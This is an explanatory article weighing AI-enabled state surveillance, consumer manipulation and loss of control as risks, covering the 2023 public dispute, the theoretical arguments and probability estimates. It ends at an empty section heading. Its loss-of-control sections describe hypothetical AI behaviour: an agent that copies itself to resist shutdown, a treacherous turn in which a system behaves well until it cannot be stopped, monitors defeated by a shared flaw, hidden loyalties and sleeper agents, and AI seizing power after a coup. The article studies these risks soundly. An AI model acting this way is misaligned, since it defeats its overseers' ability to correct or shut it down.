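# State surveillance, consumer manipulation and loss of control as risks of AI: the evidence and the dispute over priorities

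## The three harms and how the dispute between them began

Public debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is largely about harm that people do with AI systems and harm that the systems might do without anyone intending it. Governments may use AI to watch and control their populations, and companies may use it to steer what their customers buy. AI systems may also escape human control altogether, which some researchers think could end in human extinction. Since 2023, scientists, companies and officials have publicly disagreed about which of these dangers deserves attention first. The dispute has been hard to settle, partly because the evidence for each danger differs in both kind and strength.

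### Definitions

State surveillance is the systematic collection and analysis of information about people by a government. It uses AI when software does the identifying, linking or judging that officers once did by hand. For example, a camera photographs a commuter in a railway station, and a program compares her face with a police list and stores the time and place, without any officer looking at her. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI improves both the collection and the analysis of data, in blanket surveillance of whole populations as much as in the older, targeted kind.

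Consumer manipulation means influencing customers' choices against their own interests, by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Suppose the same commuter wants to cancel a subscription. The cancel button is pale grey and three pages deep, and a program that has learned from her past behaviour chooses the offer and timing most likely to make her give up. Designers call such tricks dark patterns. According to Müller, such manipulation is the business model of much of the gambling and gaming industries and has spread to low-cost airlines.

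Persuasion is broader than manipulation and covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does, including honest argument. A shop assistant who truthfully says that the cheaper kettle lasts longer is persuading. If he says that it is the last one in stock when there are forty more in the back room, he is manipulating. For Müller, the defining feature of manipulation is that it "undermines autonomous rational choice", which is easy to recognise in the kettle example but much harder elsewhere. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that rules against manipulative AI would probably also restrict useful educational, emotional and commercial applications, because manipulation is so hard to define. An experiment in which a chatbot changes people's minds is evidence about persuasion, but it is evidence about manipulation only if the chatbot deceived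 them or exploited a weakness.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency planning, takes this definition from Bengio and colleagues. For example, a company might give an AI agent (a system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, instead of only answering) the job of keeping a website running. When an employee tries to switch the agent off for repairs, it copies itself to another machine and carries on, because being off would mean failing at the job. If the employee finds the copy and deletes it, the incident does not meet the definition, because control was easily regained. If nobody can find all the copies or stop them, it does. The cause in this example is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI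 system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

Other definitions are looser. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents the Safety Report's definition alongside one from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model and does not require that the loss be hard to undo. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that, on the loosest definition, a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails already counts as loss of control. The same paper reports a scale from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It runs from "deviation", which does harm short of national consequences, through "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain with difficulty, to "strict" loss of control, which is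 permanent and as severe as possible. The claim that loss of control "has happened" therefore means different things depending on which band the writer has in mind.

Even a permanent loss of control does not have to mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows for futures in which humanity survives but has become marginal. Philosophers use the term existential risk for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Existential risk overlaps with loss of control, but a bad enough pandemic would be an existential risk without any loss of control over AI.

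### AI that obeys and AI that does not

The first two harms, unlike the third, would remain if the AI did exactly what its operator wanted. The station camera and the cancellation page harm the commuter by working as the police and the firm intend, whereas the runaway agent would have caused no harm if it had obeyed. The same distinction separates loss of control from misuse, because a thief who has an AI system break into a bank is in full control of it.

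Bengio and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, placing manipulation under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". Their report has no separate chapter on state surveillance. They limited the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered, so the lack of a chapter doesn't show that they think surveillance is unimportant.

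The line between these harms blurs in two places. A firm may train a system to raise sales, and the system may hit on deceptive methods that nobody at the firm chose. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema, that manipulative behaviour can emerge without any engineer intending it. Control might also slip away gradually, even if every system obeys its owner throughout. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists a slow process in which AI systems gain more and more economic, cultural and governmental influence as one route to loss of control.

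### The quarrel of 2023

The dispute reached a wide public with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The non-profit institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter. The signatories asked whether humanity should let machines flood its information channels with propaganda. They also asked whether it should automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace it and "risk loss of control of our civilization".

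On 31 March, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models, answered the letter through the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023). They called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary and said that its signatories had addressed none of the harms already under way. They listed worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Surveillance appears only among their examples, such as immigrants who face "digital border walls". The charge of complete neglect was unfair, because the signatories had raised propaganda and had asked for liability for AI-caused harm and for watermarks on synthetic media, a proposal that DAIR itself endorsed. The letter also cited "Stochastic Parrots". DAIR argued more convincingly that talk of digital minds shifts responsibility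 from the people who build and sell a system to the system itself. Someone who thinks that AI only ever does what its makers and owners set it to do will see little sense in fearing that it will disobey.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center added in the release, but not in the statement itself, that the world must also address the harms people were already feeling.

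Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the website of the research group fast.ai. They argued that any harm feared from a rogue AI will come sooner, and with higher probability, from a "rogue human" using AI, by which they meant "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations". They added that the executives who had signed were well placed to gain from the rules they were asking for. In June the journal Nature ran an editorial whose title called for an end to talk of tomorrow's AI doomsday. In a response from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) argued that people can worry about two things at once, and that a journal should not dismiss leading scientists' warnings as fearmongering without comparable expertise on the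 other side.

Richards and colleagues name the rival dangers most directly of these early critics. They count mass surveillance, disinformation and manipulation among the "more pressing risks" from which talk of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators. In August, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Bender and Hanna, 2023) included "an expanding surveillance dragnet" in a list of harms that began with wrongful arrests. The claim that talk of extinction draws attention or resources away from harms already occurring has become known as the distraction hypothesis. Surveys can test part of this empirical claim.

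The two sides of this dispute overlap. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that the usual division between "Ethics", concerned with present injustice, and "Alignment", concerned with extinction, is a caricature. Many people hold views from both sides, or from neither. Both sides support many of the same regulations and doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously. Several people in the dispute also have professional ties to the other side. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the fast.ai reply, is a senior adviser to the safety report that Bengio chairs. Three of the four Noema authors belong to Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec, and the fourth is a vice president at Google, some of whose executives signed the extinction statement. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, asked readers to take both kinds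 of harm seriously.

The two groups still disagree once the caricature is set aside. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how likely each group thinks it is that people will build autonomous agents they cannot control. The Alignment group generally expects this to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while the Ethics group considers the probability negligible for the foreseeable future. The groups also differ in their values. The Alignment group tends to count everyone, including future generations, while the Ethics group gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

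### Two bad futures

In April 2023, between the letter and the statement, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak published *Five Worlds of AI*, which sorts possible futures into five scenarios that cover both fears. If AI progress stalls, the result is "AI-Fizzle". If it continues and civilization remains recognisable, the result is either "Futurama", where AI does more good than harm, or "AI-Dystopia", where it does not. If civilization becomes unrecognisable, the result is either "Singularia", where AIs treat us as benevolent gods might, or "Paperclipalypse", named after the thought experiment of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and for which people are an obstacle.

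AI-Dystopia rests on the same technical assumptions as Futurama. AI remains a tool, but governments and corporations use it for surveillance on a far larger scale, a tiny elite grows rich, and existing inequalities become more entrenched. Because AI obeys them, oppressors no longer depend on human subordinates, who could refuse or subvert an order. In Paperclipalypse, AI is no longer a tool and does not obey people. It develops without needing humanity, and is either hostile to human existence or so indifferent to it that our extinction is a by-product.

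These harms call for different remedies, which may conflict. Aaronson and Barak recommend antitrust and open-science rules against AI-Dystopia, to distribute AI more widely. They think ordinary regulation could delay Paperclipalypse by at most a few years, and that perhaps only a worldwide, militarily enforced halt would prevent it. For example, Richards and colleagues argue that limits on the open release of AI models make sense if one fears an uncontrollable AI, but may hinder transparency and efforts against monopolies.

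The classification in *Five Worlds of AI* has weaknesses. Consumer manipulation has no world of its own and would fit about as well into Futurama as into AI-Dystopia, and the post says that some people might call Futurama what others call AI-Dystopia. A commenter on LessWrong complained that the chosen worlds were far apart and drew attention away from the cases in between. The post had already conceded that we might end up in a mixture of worlds or move from one to another. In a later post about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published under the same title, Aaronson wrote that the two had seen further ahead than he had and that the least he could do was "update".

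### Five measures

Comparing the harms starts with their probability and severity. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, cite the usual formula for risk, which multiplies the amount of loss by the probability that it occurs. By that formula, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is as great a risk as the certain death of eight thousand. Price and Connelly similarly use commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatens the species. There is dispute over whether to set priorities by multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

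The third measure is reversibility. A firm can refund a customer, and a government can take down its cameras, but the government may never face pressure to do so if the cameras help it stop an opposition from forming. A condition that nobody inside a society can undo any longer is called lock-in. Loss of control is the hardest of the three harms to reverse, partly because its definition excludes every case that people easily put right.

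The fourth measure is who bears the harm, since two harms can be equal in total but differ greatly in how evenly they are spread. Extinction would affect everyone, whereas surveillance usually does the most harm to people with little power to resist it, such as the migrants and women forced to wear specific clothing that DAIR mentions.

The last measure is how much difference extra effort would make. Richards and colleagues observe that humanity spends little on deflecting asteroids, because a strike is improbable and the money would come out of more pressing work. Even when a risk is improbable, though, its priority depends on how far the next million dollars would reduce it, and what the same million would do against deceptive subscription pages or unlawful face recognition. Lazar and colleagues rest much of their case on this point, because we can reduce present harms now, without waiting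 for an unpredictable scientific advance.

### What the evidence can show

Seven kinds of evidence bear on these measures, and each has limits. Theory can show that a harm is possible under certain assumptions, but not how probable those assumptions are. Documents such as contracts or leaked manuals can prove that someone built a system and for what purpose, but not whether it works. Statistical studies can estimate effects across many places if the researchers have ruled out other causes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of cyberattacks, where a rise in the numbers may come from AI or merely from better detection. Experiments are the best guide to cause and effect, but only under the conditions tested. Ethical limits make it hard to study manipulation in realistic settings, and AI models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. Market records such as prices, complaints and court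 filings show what firms did, but seldom what customers would otherwise have chosen. An incident proves that something can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. Surveys measure beliefs, which are some evidence about the world when the respondents are experts but mostly evidence of public opinion when they are not. The evidence is most limited for extinction, and Bareis and colleagues hold that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. That seems right about extinction itself but too pessimistic about the steps towards it, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown among the precursors that researchers have already begun to examine.

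## Theory: how each harm could become a catastrophe

A wrongful arrest, a deceptive subscription page and an AI agent that copies itself to one more machine all do limited damage. Nobody has observed the steps that would lead from such cases to a disaster for humanity, so the claim that they could cause one rests on argument. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, distinguish existential risks from catastrophic ones, which affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow people to recover eventually. Surveillance that gives an authoritarian government control over hundreds of millions of people is a catastrophic risk, and it becomes an existential one if nobody can ever remove that government. For all three harms, the hardest claim to argue for is that the damage would be permanent.

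### The argument for loss of control

The argument comes in many versions, most of which rest on something like these five premises:

1. AI systems will become far more capable than people at the work that brings power, such as research, strategy and hacking.
2. Training will not reliably determine what these systems pursue.
3. Most things that a system might pursue give it reasons to gain resources and to resist shutdown.
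4. The safeguards that people put around such systems will fail in at least one case that matters.
5. People will be unable to undo the result.

Together they result in a permanent loss of control. Whether extinction follows depends on what the systems then do with the land, energy and materials that people need to live.

A sceptic about AI capability can say that progress may stall, as in the "AI-Fizzle" scenario of Aaronson and Barak. One reply relies on the number of AI systems and doesn't require any single one to be a genius. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, cites an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If an AI system got as much out of each operation as a brain does, the company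 could run between a million copies (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³), all working day and night. A million competent engineers who never sleep would be a formidable force. But the calculation assumes that software can match the brain operation for operation, which is close to what the sceptic doubts.

The premise about training rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Kasirzadeh (2024) explains in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that, under this thesis, a system's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent system could have a harmful or pointless goal. The thesis shows that such a system is possible, but not that it is likely. Grey and Segerie describe how developers might build one by accident. In specification gaming, a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. For example, if developers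 reward a program for every customer complaint it closes, it may learn to close complaints without reading them. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits the intended one during training but departs from it in new situations.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whose criticism Kasirzadeh cites, object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that a system would need general intelligence of the human kind to overpower humanity, and that this includes thinking about one's goals and sometimes giving them up. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal a system already has. If they are right, no single meaning of the word makes both the capability premise and the orthogonality thesis plausible. One reply is that a system able to question its goal need not have a motive to change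 it, just as a confidence trickster may understand why people value honesty and still cheat. Instrumental skill might also be dangerous enough by itself if it extends to hacking and strategy.

Developers object, more practically, that they can watch a system misbehave, retrain it and refuse to sell it until it improves. This works for faults they can see. But a system that pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and understands that they would retrain it if they knew, has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. Grey and Segerie call this a treacherous turn, and think current systems already show early examples of misalignment.

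The premise about resources and shutdown is known as instrumental convergence. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a thought experiment, attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an AI has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. More computing power makes a proof more likely, so the AI might turn the Earth's resources into supercomputers without any malice towards the people using them. It would resist shutdown, like the agent with the website to run.

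Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, suggests several reasons why real AI agents may never be so insatiable. Current techniques may naturally produce agents with limited aims. Such agents may also be more useful, since an agent that stops at nothing is unpredictable. Simple tools with a person in charge may outperform independent agents, or the law may restrict dangerous agents. Bales does not defend these claims at length because he only assumes them for a different argument. Even a modest aim can give an agent a reason to grab resources. Suppose an agent only has to keep one website online. A second copy of itself raises the chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and a third raises it a little more. An agent that seeks the highest possible chance always has a reason to make another copy, but one that accepts 99 per cent does not need a second. The danger therefore depends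 on whether designers build in a stopping point and whether training preserves it.

Safeguards usually come in layers. Developers test a system before release, other programs monitor it, and its operator can cut off its access. If each layer misses one dangerous act in ten, and their failures are independent, together they miss only one in a thousand. Optimists can reasonably hope to add more layers. But this calculation doesn't hold when failures have a common cause. If the monitor is a copy of the system it monitors, or if the same AI helped to write all the safeguards, one trick may get past every layer, and the combined failure rate rises towards one in ten. Competition adds to the risk by giving firms an incentive to release systems before testing them adequately. Still, this premise depends more than the others on what engineers and governments decide to do, and theory can do little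 to settle it.

People supply the electricity and chips that AI runs on, so a system that killed its suppliers would soon stop working. This is an obvious objection to the claim that people could not undo the result, but a capable system could wait until robots did the supplying. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once mass-produced, though they add that robots are still far from matching people at every task. Kasirzadeh describes what might follow as a loop with nothing to check it, unlike a growing population of predators, which eventually runs short of prey. Each gain in computing power makes the system better at gaining more and leaves people less able to intervene. The need for human suppliers may therefore only delay the danger, but a delay is valuable if people use it to notice what is happening.

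### Why dictatorships have ended

*The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan, examines whether a dictatorship could become permanent, a possibility that history seems at first to count against. It covers governments, such as those of twentieth-century Russia, Germany and China, that tried to remake their subjects completely. These governments killed more than 100 million civilians, although the rulers needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. They used the rest to turn ordinary people into willing servants.

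The regimes of Stalin, Mao and Hitler did not last in the same form. In extracts published on Econlib (2005), Caplan recalls that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping allowed the Chinese to resume relatively normal lives. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after less than thirteen years. Caplan asks whether such regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. If it was luck, future rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

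Caplan's own explanation centres on succession. A ruler who believes in total control can keep it for life, but his heirs may not believe in it as much. In a post for Econlib (2010) Caplan blames the Soviet collapse on "half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev", and claims that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. A regime with freer neighbours has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world or fall dangerously behind, but what they learn demoralises them. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government, which would have no freer neighbours. In a post for Econlib (2008) he warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday might persuade people to create a world government.

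This puts a great deal of weight on the convictions of a few leaders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners who did want to save the old order detained Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow. Elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days for want of people who would shoot. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an analysis by a career-advice organisation, allows for this by naming internal resistance and external competition alongside succession. AI might weaken all of them, and the argument for permanent dictatorship then has four premises:

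1. A government with totalitarian aims, or a group that has seized power over one, will control very advanced AI.
2. AI will do the work of the informers, soldiers and officials whose consent a ruler now needs.
3. AI will carry on the regime's aims after the ruler's death.
4. No other state will be able to overthrow the regime, or to win over its elite by example.

If all four hold, the regime is locked in. Some governments will almost certainly want this. According to 80,000 Hours, the research institute V-Dem classifies about half of the world's countries as autocracies. Most autocracies are far from totalitarian, however, and a totalitarian government might not develop the most advanced AI itself. 80,000 Hours replies that such a government could buy, copy or steal the technology after someone else had invented it.

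### Ruling without helpers

In Aaronson and Barak's AI-Dystopia, the oppressors no longer need human subordinates. Davidson and colleagues examine how much that would change. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers. An informer may keep quiet about a neighbour, and soldiers often decline to join a coup. In 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him, the attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey.

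AI could make many of these refusals harmless to a ruler. Software can read messages and recognise faces without the cooperation of informers, though only statistical studies can show whether this prevents protest. Autonomous drones and robots could replace soldiers, and other systems could process permits, censor news and draw up lists of opponents. A strike loses its force if machines keep the power stations running. Once in power, the ruler could replace even the people who had helped him get there.

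Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. The first is open loyalty to one leader. In one of their examples, a government under threat of war hurriedly buys robot soldiers that developers have trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which comes first. The second is secret loyalty. A chief executive could order the company's AI workforce to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of systems, which would then build it into the generation after that. Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design. They might need only part of the army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

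A fictional scenario set in 2030 combines all three. The American government merges the leading AI projects into one and puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, and takes advice from an AI that nobody else may consult. At its suggestion, he orders his AI workforce to make every future system secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect this loyalty because no other organisation has comparable technology. The armed forces then deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that run on the new systems. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

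Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and they partly accept the objection that armies and courts would insist on AI that obeys the law. But they argue that the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about which orders are legal, and that a war or a pandemic gives leaders an excuse to skip the checks. They also accept that their argument assumes AI much more capable than anything that existed when they wrote, in April 2025. They thought it would still be very difficult to hide a loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing, although researchers had already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it.

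*AI-enabled coups*, a post that introduced the report on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, points out how similar the threat models for a coup and an AI takeover are. In both cases, very capable systems gain control of institutions in the service of aims that the public never chose, although in a coup at least one person chose them.

### Rivals, errors and disobedient machines

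Rival states are probably the greatest obstacle to a permanent dictatorship. Davidson and colleagues grant that if coup leaders controlled only one country, outsiders could stop them from making their rule permanent. But rivals may fall behind. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring about three years' worth of progress in the first four months. A country with a four-month lead might then have weapons or defences that its rivals could not match.

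A regime might also survive without conquering anyone, if other countries left it alone. 80,000 Hours calls this possibility "one country is lost", and Davidson and colleagues mention that non-interference treaties could become permanent. Its people would still have freer neighbours to compare it with, but Caplan's dilemma would be less pressing if the regime's own AI did the research it once had to send people abroad to do.

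A second weakness is that a ruler who relies on AI for information inherits its mistakes. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to know less about recent events than people do and to be easier to fool. The problem is harder if the regime is meant to outlast its ruler. Earlier rulers tried to prolong their lives through medicine; Kim Il-sung of North Korea paid for longevity research and received blood transfusions from young people. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could instead order an AI to pursue his aims after his death, with error-correcting software to keep its goals the same in every copy. Error correction can preserve the wording of an order for a very long time, but it cannot determine what the order means in circumstances its author never imagined. An AI told to protect the Party forever, for example, would have to decide what to do when the last member had died. However,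 a serious mistake threatens a regime only if somebody can exploit it, so this weakness matters much less where there are no rivals.

Rulers may also have reason to fear their own AI systems. *Last step to the throne*, a study that models long-term relations between rulers and their successors, deals with the crown prince problem, in which an heir with too much power may claim the throne earlier than the ruler would like. An AI that will run the army and the police after a dictator's death must be able to take control of them, and it may have that ability while he is still alive. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The leader has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to keep it in check. Davidson and colleagues similarly allow that a coup might succeed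 for a while, until deceptive systems took over from the coup leaders.

The two catastrophes are therefore partly alternatives. AI can preserve a dictator's aims for centuries only if training fixes what a system pursues, and the argument for loss of control rests on the premise that training doesn't do this reliably. Better methods of controlling AI would make a takeover by AI less likely, but they would make a permanent dictatorship easier if a dictator used them. A regime could still last for decades with imperfect AI and human police. But part of the disagreement over whether to fear governments or machines may depend on how hard people expect the technical problem of alignment to be.

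### From manipulated shoppers to collapse

Consumer manipulation has no comparable chain of premises. The best available starting point is Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing the world's resources. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over the years until it can no longer recover from an event it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a major effect. She takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. A disturbance spreads from one part to others, grows through feedback and pushes the whole system past a threshold, much as the failure of one power station can black out a grid.

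Her illustration, set in 2040, is called "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of its harms (manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement). AI assistants and connected devices are part of almost everything people do. Personalised propaganda and faked images have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the global economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

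Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too suspicious of one another and of the authorities to restore order. Minor faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications become serious under the strain. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and civilization may collapse for good.

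Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 spread from one region to the whole globe. Although the pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread fast, most economies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a crisis can be permanent. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that civilization could collapse and never be rebuilt, but that this is extremely improbable. The scenario's trigger also fits the theory poorly, because a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents is not a small push and might be disastrous even in a healthy society.

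A second objection is that nobody could track or predict so many small effects. Kasirzadeh sees the complexity as an advantage, because it directs attention to early warning signs and critical thresholds, and proposes using computer simulations to refine the hypothesis. That is a sensible plan, but until someone carries it out, nobody will know where the thresholds are.

Bales, at the University of Oxford, makes a closely related argument in a form that is easier to test. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to respond to it, and that no AI agent is insatiable. These assumptions exclude most of what the usual loss-of-control argument relies on. He then claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that those harms will interact, and that the result will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. The claim about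 interaction is that two harms together do much more damage than the sum of what each does separately, or *h*(A, B) ≫ *h*(A) + *h*(B), where *h* is the damage done. For example, a cyberattack on a hospital might kill ten people, and a false rumour about medicines another ten. If the rumour spreads while the hospital's computers are down, doctors can't look up what each patient needs, and the two together might kill a hundred. Interactions can also reduce harm, as when a public that expects fakes learns to check its sources, so the direction of the effect needs evidence for each pair of harms.

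In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose control gradually. In their view, the economy, culture and the state serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human participation. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to offer people something in return. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to look after them. Power gained in the economy also brings influence over politics and culture, which makes the loss harder to reverse. Citizens may still own the machines and vote on how to share the proceeds, but ownership and votes protect them only as long as institutions respect both, which they do partly because institutions and people depend on each other.

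Consumer manipulation could play a part in the argument that Kulveit and colleagues make in "Gradual Disempowerment". Customers influence the economy by choosing what to buy. If firms could use AI to make those choices for them, that influence would shrink even before anyone lost a job. But the paper's main cause is the replacement of human work, which could proceed without any deceptive selling. Consumer manipulation is also secondary in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where political propaganda is the most important form of manipulation. Bales discusses four kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, inference and surveillance, disinformation, and weapons.

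Of the three harms, consumer manipulation has the least worked-out route to catastrophe. To complete the argument, someone would have to explain how millions of private losses could lead to a public breakdown, and why the ordinary checks would fail. Customers who overspend eventually run out of money, rival sellers compete for that money, regulators can order refunds, and the victims of a deceptive subscription page can still vote. A dictator, by contrast, can use each gain in power to remove the checks on gaining more.

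The most promising way to fill the gap is through the power of the firms themselves. Davidson and colleagues mention that an AI company with a lasting monopoly could grow faster than the rest of the country until it had legally bought control of most of the country's resources. They also mention that someone with exclusive access to extremely persuasive AI might talk the public into handing over the government. They list both among the paths they left out of their analysis and make no claim about how plausible either is. In the first case, manipulating customers would be only one way to earn the money, and a monopoly that earned it honestly could be just as dangerous.

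### What the premises leave open

Bales does not estimate how probable his catastrophe is. He compares his method with that of NASA's engineers, who look for ways a space mission could fail that are plausible enough to deserve attention, without proving that any of them will happen. He also sets aside the ways AI might reduce the same harms, for instance by improving cyber defence, so his list is not a forecast. Kasirzadeh likewise leaves the probabilities to a separate investigation.

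Multiplying the probability of each premise, given that the earlier ones are true, gives the probability that all of them are true. The argument for loss of control has five premises. Assigning 80 per cent to each gives about 33 per cent for all five, while 50 per cent gives about 3 per cent and 30 per cent gives about 0.2 per cent. People who agree on every step of the reasoning can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The probability of losing control could also be higher than the product, because it could happen by a route that the five premises do not describe.

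80,000 Hours estimates the risk of permanent dictatorship over roughly the next century by multiplying three probabilities. It gives a 25 per cent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone then tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds, which comes to about 0.3 per cent. The organisation says it is very unsure of all three figures. Raising only the last one to 50 per cent would bring the result to about 3 per cent.

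Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, so his figure is not directly comparable with the one from 80,000 Hours. In the extract he quotes on Econlib, he admits that the estimate involves "guesswork". If screening for personality traits became cheap and accurate, his estimate would fall to 3 per cent where parents remained free to choose and rise to 10 per cent under extensive government regulation. The number of countries makes a much larger difference. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if that number does not decrease over the next thousand years, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country is left.

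## Documented systems of state surveillance that use AI

The argument that AI could make a dictatorship permanent depends on AI being able to do the work of informers and officials. Governments already use software for some of that work. The evidence comes from contracts, leaked files, search logs and court records, and is much stronger for some countries than for others.

### From a camera to an arrest

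Surveillance has five steps, illustrated here by the commuter in the railway station. In collection, a camera films her face, an app passes her phone's location to advertisers, and a shop stores her purchases. In identification, software attaches a name to the face or the phone. Linking is joining the records that belong to one person, which puts her face, phone and home address in a single file. Inference is drawing a conclusion from the file, such as that she will probably attend tomorrow's demonstration. In the last step, action, somebody questions her, refuses her a visa or arrests her.

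In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist Ball (2026) describes a hypothetical in which a chain of surveillance technologies is used against people protesting immigration raids in an American city. Federal agencies match the protesters' anonymous social media accounts to data they have bought, and a single login to a delivery service may be enough to make the match. Fake accounts run by AI join the protesters' private chat groups. Face recognition then identifies individuals when they cross a police line. Ball argues that all the technology for this exists and is in widespread use. He may be right about the individual technologies, but they would still have to be joined into one system that works on the day, and large government computer projects often fail at that.

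### The cost of reading

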